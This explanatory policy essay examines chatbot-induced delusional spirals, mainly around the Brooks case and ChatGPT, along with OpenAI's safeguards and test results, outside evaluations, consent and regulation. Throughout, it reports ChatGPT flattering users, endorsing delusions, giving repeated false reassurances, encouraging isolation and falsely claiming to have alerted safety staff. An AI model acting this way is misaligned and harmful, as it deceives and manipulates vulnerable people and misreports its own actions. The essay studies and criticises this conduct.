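Brooks's lawyers propose cutting off a delusional conversation, and the idea has some merit. Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep endorsing it, so that conversation may be impossible to correct.

But by then the user may have stopped talking to everyone else. A person who confides a suicidal thought and gets only a stock message with a phone number and a refusal to say more may feel rejected and be less willing to confide in a human. Someone with paranoid beliefs may take the sudden change as proof that somebody has silenced the chatbot. Others will move to a different chatbot, or coax the old character back, as one of the Stanford participants did.

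The chatbot would do better to stop discussing the theory and keep talking to the person. It could decline to run another "simulation", say why, and offer to help write a message to the user's sister. OpenAI published a similar example, in which a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts and ChatGPT tells him plainly that no aircraft can do that. It then takes him through calming exercises, suggests a professional, a friend or a crisis line, and offers to keep talking. The reply is good, but the case is fairly easy because the user describes a well-known symptom of psychosis and asks for help, whereas Brooks mostly wanted help with his mathematics.

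### What OpenAI introduced

ChatGPT was already directing users who expressed suicidal intent to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom. OpenAI then added several features:

- In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which can also send parents safety notifications about a teenager's use.
- By October 2025 ChatGPT was reminding users to take breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI was routing sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer.
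- That month it announced an update to GPT-5, made with help from more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal replies and rated the model's answers.
- On 27 February 2026, in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it announced a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify when they may need support. It later launched this as Trusted Contact.

The October post includes test results for the GPT-5 update. An "undesired" reply is one that breaks OpenAI's own guidelines.

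| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Replies that met the guidelines in automated tests, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| The same, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

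The 27% is striking because GPT-5 had seemed much better than GPT-4o at resisting delusions. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the August version failed less often in ordinary use, but it evidently had a lot of room to improve. The clinicians' judgments are more trustworthy and less flattering to the new model. In hard conversations about psychosis and similar problems, it still gave about 61 undesired replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ about what a chatbot should say.

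OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations too. That result appears under suicide and self-harm, and the accompanying chart covers users who ask for instructions. Such requests are much easier to recognise than a growing delusion. In February 2026 the company described new tests that simulate extended mental health conversations, but gave no results. In a passage quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Adler had warned about relying on companies' own reports because they tend to share information suggesting they have the problem under control.

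### What others found

Independent results are less encouraging. In a study by King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist role-played patients with various conditions. According to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*, the free version of ChatGPT-5 missed clear red flags and failed to challenge irrational beliefs. A test by two clinicians can't establish how often such failures happen, but it does show that they were still possible with GPT-5.

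A more recent lawsuit, which Michael Lines filed against OpenAI in July 2026, alleges an even plainer failure. Lines came to believe first that he was Jesus and then that ChatGPT was God, and he nearly died in a suicide attempt. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that, in his logs, ChatGPT persisted even after he said he was worried about being delusional. If the logs confirm this, ChatGPT failed to act on a clear warning from the user.

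Most of this testing grades the chatbot's replies. Morrin et al. (2026) argue that researchers should also measure what happens to people afterwards, including how certain they are of a belief, how open they are to counterevidence and how they sleep. A referral only helps if the user follows it, and the results OpenAI published in October don't show how many users did.

### Privacy and emergency contacts

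Any system that detects crises has to analyse the conversations of people who are not in one. This is easier to accept when detection leads to a gentler reply than when the company tells someone else. OpenAI sends conversations to human reviewers when it detects a user planning to harm others, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. In September 2025 it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It is unclear whether either policy would have helped Brooks, who was not threatening anyone.

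If the hypothetical detector above triggered the alerts that Brooks's lawyers want, about 15 of every 16 alerts would concern someone who was not in crisis. Each would reveal something private, perhaps to a controlling partner, and people who knew about the alerts might stop confiding in the chatbot. Someone who suspected his family of plotting against him would have a new reason to think so. The threshold for sending an alert therefore needs to be much higher than the threshold for changing the chatbot's tone.

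Trusted Contact avoids some of these problems because the user chooses the contact in advance. But users have to foresee that they might need one, and Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, had no reason to. Futurism asked what OpenAI does when its systems detect a possible crisis in someone who has not named a contact. OpenAI could partly address this gap by offering the feature to everyone when they open an account and again if their use rises sharply.

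## Warnings, consent, openness and independent oversight

Users have little reason to name an emergency contact unless they know that a chatbot might harm them. Brisson told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that they don't know this. He said that people use ChatGPT as they would Google and trust it as they would a doctor, but that nobody tells them it makes things up or is "trained to say what we want to hear".

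He overstated this a little, because ChatGPT has long shown a notice under its text box that it can make mistakes. But the notice doesn't mention the chatbot's tendency to agree with users, so someone who reads it may check a date or a dosage but has no particular reason to doubt praise.

Brisson also wanted companies to show their systems' limits and what they do not yet understand. He said company representatives talk confidently about safeguards, while the people who build the systems admit they do not fully understand them.

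Some of the people harmed think better information would have helped. Moore told the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications in April 2026 that participants had said things might have gone differently had they known they weren't talking to "the smartest thing in the world". That warning is becoming less convincing, since chatbots are now better at mathematics than nearly all their users. A warning that chatbots tend to agree with their users would stay relevant for longer.

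### The 28.4% error rate

Brisson told the House committee that AI hallucinates, or states falsehoods as fact, 28.4% of the time. He gave no source, and it is unclear where the figure comes from.

No single error rate could be right for every chatbot, because the rate depends on the model, the questions, whether the chatbot can search the web, and how the tester counts errors. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions, declines to answer 40 and gets 12 of the other 60 wrong. Its error rate is 12% of questions or 20% of answers, and harder questions would raise both. At a later hearing, Michael Barrett, a member of Parliament, said that the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, had given wrong information 66% of the time, which is a very poor result for Charlie but does not measure how often ChatGPT errs.

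An average error rate would also be a poor guide to delusional spirals, because errors within one conversation are linked. By his lawyers' count, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times and got a false reassurance every time. If each answer had an independent 28.4% chance of being wrong, the chance of 50 wrong answers in a row would be 0.284⁵⁰, less than one in a billion billion billion. Users need to know that a chatbot that has been wrong about their theory once will probably be wrong about it again.

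### Warnings, disclosure and consent

A warning briefly states a danger, for example that long conversations can reinforce false beliefs. Disclosure means publishing the facts behind the warning, including test results and known failures, so that researchers and regulators can check them. Informed consent also depends on the user. *Talking to Someone Who Isn't There*, an essay on consent and chatbots, lists five elements from clinical practice: disclosure, comprehension, the capacity to choose rationally, freedom from pressure, and explicit agreement.

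Brisson asked for better information but did not mention informed consent. Lawmakers in several states have introduced a model bill that would require consent for a different purpose. Companies would need adults' consent before training chatbots on what those adults type. EPIC, a privacy group, is promoting the bill with two other organisations.

Informed consent to psychological risk would be hard to obtain when it mattered most. Once Brisson's relative believed that ChatGPT was conscious, he could have clicked "I agree" on a consent form, but he was in no state to weigh the risk and might well have relied on ChatGPT to explain it.

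Asking for consent earlier is better, but a warning about delusions would have seemed irrelevant to Brooks when he was using ChatGPT for emails and recipes. Companies could ask again when they add a feature that changes the risk, such as memory, and briefly explain why. Even then, consent should not excuse a company that carries on as before once a user is plainly unwell, just as a patient's consent to an operation does not excuse a careless surgeon.

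Warnings are simpler, but people stop reading a message they see every day. Moore also suggested changing the interface. A chatbot could show several replies to the same message or delay its answers, which would make it feel less like a person texting. He was less keen on banning the word "I", because the result sounds strange. His colleagues were only starting to plan studies of such changes.

Showing several replies seems the most promising of these ideas. If Brooks had seen one reply praising chronoarithmics next to another pointing out a flaw in it, he would have had a reason to doubt the praise. This approach would not work if every reply flattered him, so developers would still have to reduce sycophancy.

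### Whether manipulation needs intent

Brisson told the House committee that his relative's transcripts showed "really advanced manipulation". Adler, at the same hearing, called ChatGPT's behaviour an accident.

Both can be right if manipulation means influence through attachment, flattery or isolation rather than through reasons. Telling a man that only ChatGPT believes in him is manipulative in this sense, even if nobody planned it. If manipulation requires intent, Brisson would have to show that somebody meant to influence his relative this way. It is hard to say whether a language model intends anything, so he would have to look for that intent at the company.

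A middle position is based on what the company knew. Even if a developer doesn't intend its chatbot to flatter people into delusions, it can no longer call the result an accident if it learns that this is happening and changes nothing. OpenAI staff objected to the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release. Saini, the member of Parliament who asked Brisson about emotional manipulation, also spoke of companies "knowingly" causing distress.

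These views call for different disclosures. To judge intent, outsiders need to see a company's goals, including its training objectives and its targets for daily use. Companies rarely publish these willingly, though courts can compel them to. To judge effects, outsiders need test results and data on what happened to users. Effects are the better basis for safety rules, because a user who loses touch with reality needs protection whatever the developer intended. Intent and knowledge matter more when a court decides how severely to punish a company.

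In his answer to Saini, Brisson pointed to lawsuits in the United States, asked for research into what happens to users' brains and to society, and suggested that injunctions might follow, but he did not define manipulation. When Saini objected that most of the companies are not Canadian, Brisson replied that Canadians can sue in American courts. He was right that research needs money, but courts can act on some complaints without waiting for brain research. For example, a transcript is enough to show that a chatbot falsely claimed to have alerted safety staff.

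### Studies before launch

Brisson compared chatbots with drugs. Companies test drugs on rats before giving them to people, he said, but OpenAI had in effect tested its model on 800 million users. He added that a company could withdraw a model once it knew of harmful effects.

A trial modelled on drug research would have to be large. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate, and that a new model doubles this to 0.14%. Researchers who randomly assign people to the old or the new model can estimate how many they need in each group with a standard formula:

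n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The answer is about 34,000 people per group. A study of 981 people, the size of the one by OpenAI and MIT, would on average include fewer than one person with such signs in any week.

OpenAI could still run such a trial, because ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The company could release a new model to a small random share of them, compare their signs of distress with everyone else's, and stop if the new model did worse. This would expose some people to possible harm, but far fewer than a full release would.

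Before any real person uses a model, developers should run tests like Adler's for sycophancy and simulate long conversations with deluded users. These tests can show whether a chatbot endorses delusions, though not whether people will become ill.

### The advice to the Canadian Senate

Moore, Lin and Ong turned several of these concerns into proposals for the Canadian Senate. In *Canada Policy Testimony* they ask for rules that:

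- reduce sycophancy and one-sided emotional relationships with chatbots;
- restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as sentient, as having emotions or as having extraordinary abilities;
- make companies publish their performance evaluations and safety protocols, or designate a trusted outside evaluator, or both;
- protect adults as well as minors.

They based the last point on their own research, in which everyone harmed was an adult. A law limited to minors would therefore not cover people like Brooks. The research doesn't show that adults are at greater risk than teenagers, because the absence of harmed teenagers may partly reflect whom they could recruit.

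Senator Paula Simons doubted that companies would give up humanlike chatbots, since they see commercial value in cute names and jokes. The researchers' written proposal is broad, because almost any friendly reply could suggest a "person-like" quality. A ban on chatbots claiming to be conscious or in love would be easier to enforce.

Simons also asked how governments could obtain data from the companies. Moore replied that lawmakers could compel them to share it. His team had asked AI companies for data on users' conversations, but the companies were unwilling to provide it. Without a broad sample, he said, researchers cannot estimate what percentage of users come to harm. He acknowledged that such data is very personal, and suggested that independent evaluators could work inside the companies, as they do in banking. That seems the most useful proposal of the session, because evaluators could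 study conversations without the data leaving the company.

Neither Moore nor Ong favoured a simple ban for minors. Ong wanted a separate children's product with stronger guardrails, and said many people who turn to chatbots for empathy seem to benefit. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, also note reported benefits for loneliness and mental health.

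### OpenAI's published tests and its advisers

OpenAI has become more open about its tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added measures of emotional reliance and mental health to the safety results the company publishes for its models. In September 2026, OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a set of realistic conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The benchmark covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies, and other researchers can use it.

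That month OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would investigate and disclose unexpected behaviour by its models. It came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. This is the closest OpenAI has come to Brisson's request that companies publicly disclose what they do not understand, although OpenAI decides what to report.

Adler told the House committee that AI companies "grade their own homework". He wanted them to say which risks they had considered, how they had tested for them and what they had found, and to let outsiders verify the answers. As a start, he would have accepted disclosure to a regulator rather than to the public. An open benchmark helps with verification because others can repeat the test, but developers can also tune their models to do well on it.

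Outside tests can produce a much harsher verdict. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas.

In October 2025 OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it, with eight members who work on mental health, child development and related subjects. OpenAI chose the members and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. The council may well improve the product, but it can't stop a release, so it isn't independent oversight.

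### The outside assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

OpenAI picked the organisations. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make it harder for OpenAI to refuse without a good reason.

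The assessors write their own reports, but there are limits on what they can publish. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar terms for Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

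Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so the assessors can appeal to someone above the executives. But *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned campaign page, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

Critics told NPR that the assessors' access fell well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

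For the Human Line Project, what the assessments cover matters more than the access assessors get. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, limits the initial work to alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

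Transluce's review comes closest to covering emotional harm, because it will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulation, among other things. Those tests might cover flattery and isolation, or only attempts to deceive. Transluce will read transcripts from training and testing, but its published terms don't mention customers' conversations, where delusional spirals happen.

Emotional harm was also missing from OpenAI's examples of outside testing for GPT-5, which included scheming, laboratory biology and hacking. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar emphasis on cyber and biological risks in the company's plans for testing safeguards. OpenAI has reason to want outside help with these serious dangers, but nobody has yet announced an assessment like the one Moore proposed, in which independent researchers would study a broad sample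 of real conversations for psychological harm.

### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes ChatGPT. As enacted, it requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled;
- maintain and publish a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services;
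- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services.

People harmed by a violation can sue. Moore cited California's approach to the senators as a possible model, though he called it Senate Bill 53, a separate law about catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

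California's law would have done little for Brooks even if he had lived there. He knew that ChatGPT was software, he was an adult, and the required protocol covers suicide and self-harm but not delusions. New York's law on AI companions requires reminders every three hours for adults too. A New Yorker who used a covered chatbot for 14 hours a day, as Brooks did, would see at least four reminders a day and would probably soon ignore them.

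Other American rules depend on how a company describes its product or who uses it. Illinois has restricted the use of AI to provide therapy. Undark (2025) argued that any chatbot in an emotionally sensitive conversation should have basic duties, whether or not anyone calls the conversation therapy. Such duties would suit these cases better, since neither Brooks nor Brisson's relative went to ChatGPT for treatment. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm, but its inquiry concerned children and teenagers.

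Canada had moved more slowly by the spring of 2026. Ten days after Brisson testified, AI minister Evan Solomon told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that a national strategy would come "very soon". He also pointed to planned privacy reforms, the AI safety institute Canada launched in 2024, and a bill against sexual deepfakes. None of these required companies to prevent delusional spirals. In April Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor, told the Senate committee that Canada still had no law specifically regulating AI. She was advising the government on a new version of its online harms bill.

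In August 2025, 44 American state attorneys general warned AI companies about "emotionally manipulative behavior" towards children, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. In September, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have special powers over OpenAI because of its non-profit status, wrote to the company about a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, saying that whatever safeguards it had "did not work". They also said that OpenAI's charitable mission obliges it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this, WHYY reports. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October.
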